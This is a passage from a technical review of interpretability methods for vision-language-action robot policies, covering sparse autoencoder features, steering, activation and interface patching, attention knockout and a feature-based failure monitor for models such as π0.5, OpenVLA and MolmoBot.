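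The method depends on few features being present at once. If the features for "gripper closing" and "hand above the bowl" are both present with strength 2, the activation is (1, 1.73) and the coefficients are (1, 1, 0). The SAE identifies the right two features but gives each only half its strength.

Accurate reconstruction isn't enough to single out a useful code. The activation (2, 0) equals $2d_1$, but it also equals $3d_1 + d_2 + d_3$, because the three directions add up to zero. The second code would wrongly include the bowl and the drawer. Training therefore adds a cost for large coefficients:

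$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i c_i.$$

Both codes reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the sparsity penalty is $2\lambda$ for the first and $5\lambda$ for the second. Another way to enforce sparsity is to keep a fixed number of the largest coefficients and set the rest to zero. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* keeps 64 per token. For π0.5's action expert, its SAEs map each activation of 1,024 numbers to 8,192 possible features, of which fewer than 1 percent are active for any one token.

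This loss uses no labels for bowls, grasps or actions, so a person or a program must work out what each SAE feature means by comparing its activity with what was happening in the scene. A probe doesn't need this step because its label defines what it predicts. The loss also rewards the SAE for reproducing the activation's largest variations, whether or not the robot's movement depends on them.

### General and memorised features

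In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on π0.5 and OpenVLA. Most of the features they found corresponded to memorised sequences from particular training demonstrations. For example, a feature might be active while the robot repeats one recorded approach to one bowl, and almost never otherwise. A minority of features corresponded to movements or properties that recur across tasks and scenes.

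They separated the two kinds with a classifier that uses statistics of each feature's activity. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), which reuses these statistics to compare several models, lists four: the share of episodes in which the feature appears, how often it switches on, how long it stays on relative to the episode, and how strongly it responds. A feature that switches on briefly at every grasp appears in many episodes for a short time, whereas one that stays on for most of a single demonstration appears in few episodes for a long time. In *Beyond Task Success*, people label a sample of features by hand, and the classifier uses those labels to classify the rest. These statistics measure how widely a feature occurs, so a feature that responds to the start of every episode could also count as general.

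Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) report in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* that Swann's group classed at most one feature in ten as general, and fewer than one in two hundred on OpenVLA. Fine-tuning on small robot datasets increased memorisation, while DROID's larger and more varied recordings led to more general features. Knowledge insulation, a training method that stops the action expert's corrections from changing the backbone, also led to more general features.

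Swann and colleagues also edited single features while the robot ran. On LIBERO, steering general features changed the robot's behaviour in ways that matched the features' meanings, and the same feature worked in different tasks and scenes. On a physical arm in the DROID setup, they left the instruction empty and used features of π0.5 to steer which object the robot chose. This shows that a feature can supply a target when the instruction gives none, but not that it could override a request for a different object.

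Grant, Zhao and Wang also point out that an object and its usual location vary together during training, so a feature that sends the arm to the cup may represent either the cup or the place where it usually stood. They therefore transplant whole activations from one task to another, which can tell the two apart.

### Features that change at events

Labeling features by watching video can take a person a long time per feature. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) automates the search by starting from the robot's movement. For each rollout of OpenVLA or π0.5 on LIBERO, a program finds the fewest points, called keyframes, whose connecting straight lines stay within a fixed distance of the hand's path. Each rollout yields between four and seven keyframes on average, often at moments such as a grasp or release. The program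 then groups similar keyframes from the same task by camera image, robot state and time, and keeps the groups that recur in at least half of the task's episodes. The paper calls these groups events.

Every SAE feature gets a score for how its activity changes around the keyframe of an event. The score is high if the activity spikes, steps up or steps down there. The program first subtracts each feature's average activity, so a feature that rises from 2 to 5 when the gripper closes outranks one that stays at 9 throughout.

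To test the top features, Jin and colleagues suppressed them one at a time. They subtract the feature's contribution from the activation and leave everything else as it was:

$$h' = h + (\alpha - 1)\,c_i\,d_i,$$

with $\alpha = 0$ for complete removal. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the top features of each ranking. "Most active" ranks features by their average activity over the whole task.

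| Model and layer | No edit | Event-aligned | Most active | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0 | 48.8 | 63.5 | 68.7 |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 11 | 96.8 | 94.2 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 5 | 96.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 73.0 |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 17 | 96.4 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 89.3 |

In OpenVLA, features chosen for their timing around events matter more than features chosen only for being active. Ranking features by events has no such advantage in π0.5, where removing one feature from the backbone barely affects the robot, and removing almost any highly ranked feature from the action expert destroys the behaviour. Jin and colleagues interpret this collapse as broad sensitivity rather than evidence that the features belong to particular events. For both OpenVLA and the action expert, success also fell by nearly the same amount on tasks other than the one used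 to select the feature. A feature whose activation rises sharply when the robot grasps a bowl may therefore be part of a computation that every movement depends on.

Failure is a crude measure because a robot can fail in many ways. Jin and colleagues therefore also scaled up features of the action expert and measured how high the robot lifted a bowl. At $\alpha = 1.5$, scaling one feature raised the average lift by 6.1 centimetres, and scaling another in a different task raised it by 7.2 centimetres. The robot succeeded in all 30 trials with the first feature and all 20 with the second. The first feature was randomly sampled rather than found by the ranking. On a physical arm that had to approach red or yellow chips, suppressing a feature in layer 17 left the hand farther from the requested chips, but the edits did not reliably control which colour the arm approached.

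### A gripper feature from an SAE trained on text

Khan, Boskov and colleagues skipped the training step in *Controlling Vision–Language–Action Policies through Sparse Latent Directions* (2025). Their robot model, Magma, contains the language model LLaMA-3, for which other researchers had already trained an SAE on text. They inserted this SAE at layer 25 and collected pairs of inputs that differed only in whether the right action was to open or close the gripper. They averaged the differences between the two sets of coefficients,

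$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big(c^{\text{open}}_j - c^{\text{close}}_j\big),$$

and added a multiple of $v$ to the coefficients while the robot ran. In a simulated task, putting a carrot on a plate, the gripper then opened more often. One feature, number 4909, contributed the most to the difference.

This suggests that some directions from the original language model remain after robot training and still affect actions. The evidence is limited to one binary behaviour in one simulated task. Steering feature 4909 also changed many other features, so the edit wasn't confined to the gripper. Khan and colleagues replaced the whole activation with the decoder's output, which includes any errors the text-trained SAE makes on robot data. They don't report how the gripper behaved with the unsteered reconstruction, so some of the effect could come from those errors. They also had to choose the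 behaviour in advance to make the pairs, as they would for a probe.

### Explaining failures with named features

Ahmed and colleagues argue that Swann's group found so few general features because of how it built and named them. Swann's group trained its SAEs on the average of all the tokens in a frame, and a person named each feature after looking at the episodes in which it was active. Ahmed and colleagues instead train the SAE on each token separately and use a fixed rule to name features from a list of concepts. Some concepts describe the present state ("bowl grasped") and others the next decision ("gripper closing next"). A feature gets a concept's name if the concept is true in at least 90 percent of the cases in which the feature fires (precision) and the feature fires in a minimum share of the cases in which the concept is true (recall). They keep the name only if the feature passes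 the same test on new episodes.

On OpenVLA, the names given to SAE features still applied at new starting positions and on a task that no part of the method had used. Ahmed and colleagues also applied the same naming rule to individual coordinates, random directions and an SAE trained on an untrained copy of the model, and it matched none of them to a concept. On the models with an action expert, the rule also matched raw coordinates to some movements, and the SAE's advantage was largest for the robot's state.

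Ahmed and colleagues disagree with Swann's group less than they seem to, because they test whether a given concept has a reliable feature, while Swann's group estimated what share of all features is general. The SAE for OpenVLA has 16,384 features, so even if only one in two hundred were general, there would be about 80, enough to cover a short list of concepts. Using a list also brings back some of the advance choice that SAEs were meant to avoid. Features for anything outside the list go unnamed, and the failure monitor ignores them.

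To test whether the named features affect movement, Ahmed and colleagues held one at a time at a high value throughout a rollout. In OpenVLA, this drove the arm in the named direction for twelve of fourteen movement concepts, and the share of steps in that direction rose from at most 25 percent to at least 92 percent. In π0.5, the arm moved along the named axis but in the opposite direction, so an accurate name was not enough to predict the effect of an edit. Raising a feature that accurately indicated +x movement reduced the share of +x steps from 36 to 6 percent, while with random features the share was 48 percent. They found the same reversal when they steered with directions from supervised probes.

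The monitor records whether each named feature is on, how much of the time it has been on recently and how often it switches. A linear model turns these numbers into a failure score. Because the model is linear, the score splits exactly into a contribution from each feature, and the largest contributions serve as the explanation. Suppose the gripper closes before it reaches the bowl. A camera can't show whether the robot model represented the bowl's position wrongly or commanded the gripper to close too early. If "gripper closing next" was on while "gripper near the bowl" was off, the monitor reports an early command to close. A language model then writes a short note using only this record and the robot's instruction.

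In simulation, the monitor for π0.5 had an AUROC of 0.991, compared with 0.988 for one that used the full activations. It raised false alarms in 3 percent of successful episodes, compared with 6 percent, and its median alarm came 10 steps after the failure began, compared with 25. Using named features therefore did not reduce accuracy. On a physical arm, the same kind of monitor scored 0.70 on one task and 0.60 on another, with uncertainty ranges that include chance performance. Operators had cut off failing attempts after about two seconds, which left little of each failure to detect.

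The explanations were less successful than the alarms. The notes identified the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures and about a third of π0.5 failures. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the concepts covering too few stages of the tasks.

The naming rule adds another uncertainty. Suppose the bowl is in the gripper at 1,000 recorded tokens, and a feature fires at 300 tokens, 285 of which are among those 1,000. Its precision is 95 percent, but its recall is only 28.5 percent. When the feature fires, the bowl is almost certainly in the gripper. When it does not fire, that is only weak evidence that the bowl is not there, because the feature misses 715 of the 1,000 tokens. A conclusion based on a feature not firing, such as "the policy never represented the grasp", is therefore weaker than one based on a feature firing, such as "the policy was about to close the gripper".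 The contributions also explain only why the alarm went off, which may not be why the robot failed.

### Accurate reconstructions that make robots fail

Feature names and scores describe the part of the activation that the SAE captures. To check whether this part is enough for the robot, researchers can replace the activation with its SAE reconstruction during a rollout. If the reconstruction preserves the information the movement depends on, the robot should succeed about as often as it does with the original activation.

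Jin and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on layer 16 of OpenVLA that explained 99.9 percent of the activations' variance, but replacing the activations with its reconstruction cut the success rate from 68 percent to zero. Of the four layers they tested, only the last, layer 31, kept a success rate well above zero, at 35 percent. OpenVLA generates each action one number at a time, selecting a bin for each, so a small error can change one number and affect the ones that follow. Failed rollouts usually ended with the arm hardly moving. The camera image then stayed the same, so the model kept outputting the same tiny action. π0.5 outputs continuous numbers, and its success rate stayed above 95 percent at every layer they tested.

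π0.5 fails in a different test. The action expert uses 50 tokens, one for each action in the chunk, and a researcher can train an SAE on each token's vector or on the average of all 50. Grant, Zhao and Wang compared the two. The SAE trained on averages had an $R^2$ above 0.95, but when they wrote its output back to all 50 positions, success over the four LIBERO subsets fell from 89.9 to 3.3 percent. With the per-token SAE, it was 81.3 percent.

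A simplified case shows how both numbers can be right. Suppose the 50 vectors encode the planned height of the hand, which falls steadily from 10 centimetres to zero. Their average encodes 5 centimetres, and the SAE can reproduce that average almost perfectly. Writing the result back to every position keeps the hand at 5 centimetres, so it never reaches the bowl. The $R^2$ doesn't measure this loss because averaging removed the differences between positions before the SAE received its input.

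The number of active features per token also matters. Reducing it from 128 to 32 cut the per-token SAE's success on the Goal subset at layer 11 from 28 of 30 attempts to 15. Averaging did badly at both settings.

Not every model collapses. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over layers, with the reconstruction written back in place of the activation.

| Model | No SAE | Per-token SAE | SAE on averages |
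|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, action expert | 89.9 | 81.3 | 3.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4 | 80.1 | 7.3 |
| X-VLA | 95.2 | 50.6 | 80.4 |
| SmolVLA, action expert | 67.3 | 67.2 | 66.4 |
| GR00T N1.5, action network | 83.9 | 80.0 | 82.6 |

The choice between per-token processing and averages makes no difference for SmolVLA, and X-VLA does much better with averages. Earlier versions of the study called per-token processing essential for VLAs in general, and Jin and colleagues cite it for that claim. One of those versions covered only ACT and the two models that collapse with averages, π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT. The latest version covers five models and concludes that the right choice depends on the architecture.

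The effect of averaging also depends on where the SAE is placed and what it has to preserve. In π0.5's backbone, an SAE on averages causes complete failure in layers 0 to 12 but allows success rates of 60 to 85 percent in layers 14 to 17. In X-VLA, averaging preserves most ordinary rollouts but erases the instruction. Grant, Zhao and Wang replaced the instruction with meaningless filler, then added back the difference the original instruction makes to the activations. This restored the requested task in 50 of 90 attempts. The same addition worked in 54 of 90 attempts after a per-token SAE, but in 2 of 90 after an SAE on averages.

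### Writing back a change instead of a replacement

The collapse also depends on how the SAE's output returns to the model. Instead of replacing the activations, a researcher can keep them and add only the change that the SAE makes to the average. With $h_p$ for the original vector at position $p$ and $\delta$ for this change,

$$h'_p = h_p + \delta.$$

Every position receives the same $\delta$, so the difference between any two positions does not change: $h'_p - h'_q = h_p - h_q$. In the example of the falling hand, a $\delta$ equivalent to one centimetre of height raises the whole path by that amount, but the hand still comes down.

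In single test conditions, this residual write-back raised success from 0 to 73.3 percent on OpenVLA-OFT, from 2 to 82 percent on GR00T N1.5, and from 3.3 to 100 percent on X-VLA. Grant, Zhao and Wang did not try it on π0.5. The low starting rates for GR00T and X-VLA seem inconsistent with the table, where both models succeed about 80 percent of the time under replacement. According to the paper's introduction, X-VLA and GR00T tolerate averages only with residual write-back, but according to its results section, all the averaged figures come from replacement. Until someone resolves the contradiction, OpenVLA-OFT is the clearest case of a collapse that residual write-back removes.

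The recovery is also weak evidence that the averaged features contain enough information to produce the movement. If the SAE reproduces the average well, $\delta$ is close to zero and the robot runs on nearly its original activations, so its success shows only that the write-back does little harm. The replacement test checks whether the features are sufficient, and π0.5 failed it.

Averages can nevertheless be enough to read or shift a single quantity. A linear probe applied to the average of $n$ vectors gives the average of its outputs on the separate vectors,

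$$w \cdot \bar{h} + b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p=1}^{n} (w \cdot h_p + b),$$

so information that many positions share survives. Bhardwaj and colleagues could read task progress from averages for this reason. Shifting a quantity by the same amount everywhere needs only one direction and a residual write-back. Swann's group could therefore steer π0.5 with features from averaged tokens even though averages can't replace the action expert's activations. A successful edit of this kind doesn't require the SAE to have captured the rest of the movement.

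### Removing one feature often changes nothing

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* finds features for a concept, such as "open" or "bowl", by multiplying two numbers. The first is how much more active a feature is in tasks that involve the concept than in other tasks (the difference in means divided by the standard deviation). The second is how often the feature is among the 64 active ones. On LIBERO's Long subset, the best features of π0.5's action expert separated the tasks that involve a concept from the others without error. But some features could separate a small group of tasks largely by responding to the scenes, because the dictionary has thousands of features and the subset has only ten tasks, most with their own scene.

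Ablation, which sets a feature's coefficient to zero, tests whether the model depends on that feature. Grant, Zhao and Wang ablated single features in about 15,000 combinations of concept and task. Ablation had no effect on success in 28 percent of combinations for SmolVLA, 54 percent for π0.5, 59 percent for GR00T N1.5, 82 percent for X-VLA and 92 percent for OpenVLA-OFT. But in most layers of π0.5's action expert, at least 40 percent of ablations lowered success by 50 percentage points or more, consistent with the collapses Jin and colleagues saw there.

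Scoring features by their association with a concept did not identify the ones the robot needed. On LIBERO's Object subset, removing features of π0.5 chosen this way left the success rate at 93 percent. Removing features chosen for their correlation with the robot's movements lowered the rate by 14 percentage points, though these features carry little information about the concept.

If ablating a feature has no effect, the model may not use that feature, or another feature may carry the same information. For example, features A and B might both indicate that the target is the red cup, with either one enough to send the arm there. Removing only one would change nothing, but removing both would make the arm miss. Testing each feature separately would therefore wrongly suggest that the model uses neither. Grant, Zhao and Wang favour the second explanation and conclude that the models spread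 concepts redundantly over several features.

The name "red-cup feature" means only that the feature is active when the target is the red cup. Because of redundancy, an operator who turned it off to keep the robot away from the cup might find that the arm still went there. Which features an SAE finds also depends partly on the training run. Two SAEs that Ahmed and colleagues trained on OpenVLA from different random starts shared 81 to 83 percent of their named features.

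Testing features in pairs would expose redundant ones, but a dictionary of 8,192 features contains more than 33 million pairs, and each test takes several rollouts. Researchers can instead group features before testing them. They can also look for units with more than one direction, as *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) does.

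## Testing whether the motor controller uses what can be read

Like an SAE feature, a quantity that a probe can read may not affect what the robot does. Even if a linear probe can predict the cup's position from the handoff, the action expert may respond to different directions in those vectors than the probe does.

Suppose the handoff contains only two numbers, $h = (x, c)$, where $x$ is the target's sideways position and $c$ is 1 if the instruction contains the word "please" and 0 if it doesn't. The action expert begins by multiplying $h$ by the matrix $W = (1\;\;0)$, so $Wh = x$. A probe with weights (0, 1) recovers $c$ perfectly, but changing $c$ has no effect on the arm. More generally, a change $d$ to the activation has no effect on the next step if $Wd = 0$, and a matrix that turns many numbers into fewer always has such directions. The keys and values that π0.5's action expert receives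 are shorter than the activations they are computed from, so some of what a probe can read at a layer may never reach the action expert from that layer. Later layers could still pass it on in another form. To test whether the action expert uses the information, researchers change the activations while the model runs and measure how the movement changes.

### Activation, interface and attribution patching

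Activation patching needs two runs that differ in one chosen respect, such as the object named in the instruction. The researcher saves activations from the donor run, starts the recipient run, and overwrites its activations at layer $\ell$ and token positions $T$:

$$z_{\ell,T}(x) \leftarrow z_{\ell,T}(x').$$

Here $x$ is the recipient's input and $x'$ is the donor's. The later layers compute from the mixture. With the noise held fixed, any change in the action comes from the patch. The patch's effect can reach the action expert through any later layer, so the experiment shows where in the backbone the information can be altered, but not where the action expert reads it.

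Interface patching changes only what the action expert receives. The action chunk is

$$a = A\big(s,\, C_1(x), \dots, C_M(x);\, \epsilon\big),$$

where $A$ is the action expert, $s$ is the robot's state, $\epsilon$ is the noise, and $C_j(x)$ is what the backbone supplies to block $j$ of the action expert. The researcher replaces one or more of the $C_j(x)$ with the donor's $C_j(x')$ and leaves the backbone's own computation alone. The other connections still supply the recipient's information, so a single connection has to outweigh them to redirect the arm.

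Every patch costs another run of the model, and a thorough search covers every layer and many groups of tokens. Attribution patching estimates the effects at all layers from two forward passes and one backward pass, which computes how fast a score $\mathcal{M}$ would change with each activation. With a "clean" run on the original instruction and a "corrupt" run on an altered one, the first-order estimate for layer $\ell$ is

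$$\mathrm{AP}(\ell) = \big(h_\ell^{\text{clean}} - h_\ell^{\text{corrupt}}\big)^{\top}\, \nabla_{h_\ell^{\text{corrupt}}} \mathcal{M}.$$

The formula assumes that the score changes at a constant rate between the two activations. Suppose the score is the squared error $h^2$, and a single activation $h$ is 3 in the corrupt run and 1 in the clean one. An exact patch changes the score by 1 − 9 = −8. The rate of change at 3 is 6, so the estimate is (1 − 3) × 6 = −12. The estimate can also miss a real effect if the score is flat at the corrupt activation. Researchers therefore use attribution patching to pick out promising layers, then check those layers with exact patches.

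### Swapping an apple and a banana

*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* applied activation and interface patching to MolmoBot, π0.5 and MolmoAct2, with more than 775,000 patches in total. The experiments used 13 pairs of household objects. Each pair sat in front of a robot arm in two layouts, with left and right swapped, and the robot was asked for each object in both layouts.

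In one example, an apple is on the left, a banana is on the right, and the instruction is "pick up the apple". Without a patch, the arm reaches left. The donor run can differ in its layout, its request, or both. The table shows where the arm should go after a patch that carries only one kind of information.

| Donor run | Patch carries the layout | Patch carries the requested object | Patch carries the target's location |
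|---|---|---|---|
| Objects swapped, banana requested | right | right | left |
| Same layout, banana requested | left | right | right |
| Objects swapped, apple requested | right | left | right |

In the first row, the donor's banana is on the left, so both runs have a target on the left. A patch that carries only the request sends the arm right, to the banana in the recipient's scene, while one that carries only the target's location leaves the arm going left. Each kind of information leaves the arm's direction unchanged with exactly one of the donors, so the three results together can distinguish the kinds of information.

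The researchers reconstructed the hand's path from the predicted actions and measured how far a patch moved it towards the other object. With $\tau_o$ for the unpatched path, $\tau_{\text{patch}}$ for the patched one and $\tau_{\text{ref}}$ for the path the model produces in the original scene when the instruction names the other object, the normalised trajectory shift is

$$E = \frac{(\tau_{\text{patch}} - \tau_o)\cdot(\tau_{\text{ref}} - \tau_o)}{\lVert \tau_{\text{ref}} - \tau_o \rVert^2}.$$

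For a worked example, reduce each path to its end point and give the sideways position and height in centimetres. The unpatched hand ends at (−10, 0) and the reference at (10, 0). If the patched hand ends at (4, 3), the patch has moved it by (14, 3), while the full distance to the reference is (20, 0). Then

$$E = \frac{14 \times 20 + 3 \times 0}{20^2} = 0.7.$$

The patch has taken the hand 70 percent of the way. The three centimetres of extra height don't count, because they are at right angles to the line between the two end points. To check that $E$ wasn't missing large movements of this kind, the researchers also measured total displacement in every direction, which peaked at the same layers.

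They patched the connections to the action expert one at a time and in groups of three adjacent connections. The table gives the highest $E$ for each model, averaged over the two donors whose target is in a different place.

| Model | One connection | Three adjacent connections |
|---|---|---|
| MolmoBot | over 0.50 | close to 0.70 |
| π0.5 | over 0.35 | over 0.70 |
| MolmoAct2 | nearly 0.30 | over 0.40 |

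In MolmoBot, influence peaked at layer 24 of 36, and most other single connections had little effect. *Causal Analysis* concludes that one to three adjacent layers supply most of what shapes the movement. This fits MolmoBot and π0.5 well, but in MolmoAct2 patching the best three connections moved the hand less than halfway to the other object. Patching every connection except the strongest ones had a much smaller but still appreciable effect, so the other connections also contribute, at least when they all change together. $E$ is an average, so it doesn't show how single runs behave. An $E$ of 0.5 could mean that half of the patched runs went all the way to the banana, or that every run stopped between the two fruits.

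With the first donor, which has the objects swapped and requests the banana, patching a connection or group of three never moved the path by more than 0.022 in any model. This fits the last column of the earlier table, in which the connections supply the target's location. However, an interface patch replaces the vectors at all tokens, so it could also transfer the donor's layout and request together, and the action expert could work out from them that the banana is on the left. To test this, the researchers patched only the image tokens, only the noun or only the text at the same layers in the backbone. If the request and the layout were still separate there, one of these patches would have sent the arm to the right. None produced a shift above 0.05 with this donor, whereas patches at these layers produced shifts of 0.42 to 0.88 with the other two donors.

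### From the noun to the location

Replacing the most important camera's image tokens with the donor's in the early layers of the backbone moved the path nearly all the way to the other object whenever the donor's layout was different. The most important camera was the wrist camera for π0.5 and MolmoBot and the outside camera for MolmoAct2.

Replacing the noun's vector in the early layers changes which object the arm goes to. If the vector for "banana" comes from a scene with the banana on the left and is patched into a scene with the banana on the right, the arm goes right. At this depth, the vector therefore carries the object's identity and not its location, which would have sent the arm left. Replacing the vector has less and less effect in later layers.

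In the middle and later layers, the location appears at other text tokens. The best evidence comes from the donor with the same instruction but a different layout. The text vectors start out identical in the two runs because the words are the same, but replacing them with the donor's at a later layer sends the arm to the other side. The location must therefore have entered these vectors from the image.

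In MolmoAct2 the researchers searched for the smallest groups of tokens that keep most of this effect. At layer 18, four tokens kept 89 percent of it: the noun, the full stop after the task sentence, the "The" that begins the next sentence, and the "the" in a later phrase about the robot's current state. Training probes only on tokens with a relevant meaning would have missed the full stop. At layer 22, five tokens kept 77 percent, four at sentence boundaries and the fifth a marker at the point where the model turns to the action. The search favours tokens that happened to work on the noise it used, but the groups kept a similar share on other noise, between 72 and 90 percent.

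π0.5 also stores the location at image tokens. Patching its image tokens in the middle layers redirected the arm even when the donor had the same images and only the request differed. In the other two models, whose image tokens can't take in the instruction, this patch has no effect.

These experiments show where the information can be transferred, but it may also exist elsewhere. The test has only two possible outcomes, left and right, so the information described as the target's location might be a coordinate or a more detailed plan of the reach. All the patches apply to the first timestep of an episode, when the robot is in the same state in every run and both objects are in view. The action expert may draw on other layers later, when the fingers are closing around the fruit.

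### Removing the other connections

If the action expert needs only a few connections, a model without the others should still work. The researchers built several versions of MolmoBot whose action experts receive information from only one or three backbone layers. They trained some from the original vision-language model and adapted others from the finished robot model with 50,000 further training steps. Each version attempted the same 3,000 simulated episodes, 1,000 for each of three tasks: picking up an object, placing it somewhere, and placing it next to another object. The table gives the average success rate in percent. An episode counts as a success if the robot reached the goal at any time.

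| Connections kept | Training | Success |
|---|---|---|
| All 36 | released model | 46.9 |
| Layers 23 to 25 | from the vision-language model | 46.7 |
| Layer 24 | from the vision-language model | 45.6 |
| Layers 23 to 25 | adapted | 45.1 |
| Layer 24 | adapted | 44.5 |
| Layer 12 | adapted | 17.8 |

The margin of error is 1.7 points for each of the first five rows, so keeping only three of the 36 connections made no measurable difference. The backbone can then stop after layer 25, which cut the time per action chunk from 311 to 209 milliseconds.

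The layer 12 control tests whether any single connection would work after some retraining. The fair comparison is with the adapted version that keeps layer 24, because it had the same amount of training. That version succeeded two and a half times as often, which agrees with the patching results, in which the target's location forms only in later layers. But layer 12 is far from the peak, and a control at layer 20 or 28 would have shown more precisely how much the choice of layer matters.

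All the reduced models were trained after their connections were removed, so their success shows that three layers contain enough information for an action expert that has learned to rely on them. The released model's action expert may use more layers, as the remaining effects outside the peak suggest.

The reduced models complete whole tasks, including grasping and placing, so a narrow handoff is enough for the later phases too. On the concern about the first timestep, *Causal Analysis* argues that success would have dropped if those phases needed very different connections. But a retrained action expert could have learned to rely on only the three layers in phases where the original used others.

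The same design worked on a physical arm. The researchers fine-tuned two versions of π0.5 on DROID, one with all 18 connections and one with only layers 14 to 16, and tested each in 100 trials across seven tabletop tasks. The reduced version succeeded in 67 trials and the full one in 64. With so few trials, the true difference could be anything from a loss of about 10 percentage points to a gain of about 16. The reduced version did better on some tasks and worse on others. It put a mug in a bin in 8 of 10 trials, compared with 3 for the full version, but put a marker in a mug in 10 of 20, compared with 15. It was also faster, taking a median of 26.5 seconds per successful trial, compared with 34.9. It used only about 5 percent less computation, so the speed must come from different movements.

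### Blocking attention

Patching replaces information with other information, whereas attention knockout removes a route for information by preventing one group of tokens from attending to another. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) blocked routes at all layers of π0.5 and OpenVLA and ran 200 LIBERO episodes per subset. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model | Blocked attention | Long | Goal | Spatial | Object |
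|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | none | 93.5 | 96.0 | 98.5 | 99.5 |
| π0.5 | from actions to text | 39.0 | 96.5 | 99.0 | 98.0 |
| π0.5 | from actions to image | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| π0.5 | between image and text | 0.0 | 11.5 | 77.0 | 71.5 |
| π0.5 | between image and text, and from actions to text | 71.5 | 10.5 | 70.5 | 46.0 |
| OpenVLA | none | 58.0 | 74.5 | 75.5 | 74.0 |
| OpenVLA | from actions to text | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
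| OpenVLA | from actions to image | 1.0 | 16.0 | 44.0 | 32.5 |
| OpenVLA | between image and text | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The Goal column is the most useful because its tasks require the instruction. When π0.5's action tokens couldn't attend to any text, the robot still did the requested task in 96.5 percent of episodes. When image and text tokens couldn't exchange information, success fell to 11.5 percent. The instruction evidently reaches the action expert through the image tokens, where the patching experiments also found it. OpenVLA's image tokens come before the instruction and can't attend to it, so its action tokens have to get the instruction from the text.

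Shi and colleagues also blocked routes at single layers. On the Long subset, blocking π0.5's access to the image tokens at only its most vulnerable layer cut success to 4 percent, while OpenVLA was vulnerable over a broader range of layers. This evidence from a different method, on simulated tasks run from start to finish, supports a narrow handoff in π0.5.

A collapse after a knockout can mean that the model needed the blocked information, or that the block produced vectors the model can't handle. In the Long column, π0.5 never succeeded when image and text couldn't exchange information, but success rose to 71.5 percent when Shi and colleagues also prevented the action tokens from attending to the text. Removing more information can't normally help a robot, so the first knockout must have done harm beyond the loss of information. Perhaps text vectors that had never taken in the image were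 so unlike those in training that they misled the action expert, and hiding them removed the problem. Shi and colleagues therefore call the blocked routes necessary only under the intervention they define. They do show that the damage depends on the route, since hiding the instruction tokens alone lowered π0.5's success by only 1.3 points, while hiding the image tokens lowered it by 95.9.

### Instructions that are readable but often make no difference

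The action expert uses the information that passes through the narrow handoff, but it often doesn't use information about the instructions, even when that information is present. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang gave robot models altered prompts in unchanged scenes. The prompts were either empty, told the robot not to do the task, named a different object, or added a manner of moving such as "slowly". A linear probe on late layers identified the kind of prompt with over 99 percent accuracy in every model that takes instructions.

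When the prompt said "do not" before the task, π0.5 did the task anyway in 29 of 30 attempts, compared with 26 of 30 for the ordinary instruction. The sample is small, but large enough to rule out that the robot usually obeyed the "do not".

Success with an empty prompt depended on both the model and the scene. Each table cell gives the success rate in percent with the right instruction, followed by the rate with an empty prompt.

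| Model | Goal | Object | Spatial | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 92.6 → 5.8 | 91.0 → 31.6 | 91.0 → 55.0 | 86.4 → 56.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.0 → 12.0 | 100.0 → 96.0 | 92.0 → 58.0 | – |
| X-VLA | 94.0 → 10.0 | 100.0 → 60.0 | 98.0 → 48.0 | 87.6 → 28.0 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 97.0 → 0.0 | 93.0 → 70.0 | – | 83.0 → 67.0 |
| SmolVLA | – | 89.2 → 0.0 | – | – |

Grant, Zhao and Wang conclude that all the models encode the prompt but use it only when the scene doesn't reveal the goal. The Goal column fits this well, because the scene leaves several tasks open and every model they tested there needs the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT also fits in the Object column, where it loses only 4 points without a prompt.

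The other models are less consistent with this pattern. In the Object subset, the scene is enough to identify the task, yet with an empty prompt π0.5's success rate fell by 59 points and SmolVLA failed all 500 attempts. SmolVLA also failed all 12 attempts with prompts that were empty, one token long or irrelevant, but succeeded in 11 of 12 with the true instruction. A different SmolVLA checkpoint, trained on the MetaWorld benchmark, succeeded on easy tasks 82 percent of the time without a prompt and 85 percent with one. An empty prompt removes the name of the task, but it is also unlike anything in the fine-tuning data, so a drop in success doesn't show which caused it.

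Prompts that name the wrong object have a different problem, which is that the simulator still scores the original task. A robot that correctly carried out the altered instruction would count as a failure. With such prompts, GR00T N1.5 succeeded in 50 percent of Object tasks and in none of the Goal tasks, but the Goal result may mean that the model followed its instructions.

As with the robot's own state, the probe may only be detecting input that the layers preserved, such as the word "don't". Its accuracy therefore isn't evidence that π0.5 represents what "do not" means for the task and then fails to use it.

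Grant, Zhao and Wang also found direct evidence that the models can use the instruction's vectors. When they replaced the instruction with filler, as in their SAE test on X-VLA, π0.5 completed the chosen task in 12 of 150 attempts on the Goal subset. They then kept the filler but, at one backbone layer, overwrote the activations at the instruction's tokens with averages recorded under the true instruction. The robot succeeded in 137 of 150 attempts, compared with 139 with the real instruction. The edit for another task produced only 2 successes. In SmolVLA, the same kind of edit raised success from 0 to 44 of 50 attempts, compared with 46 with the real instruction. The same model can therefore depend on the instruction in one scene and hardly respond to it in another.

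### Which words change the movement

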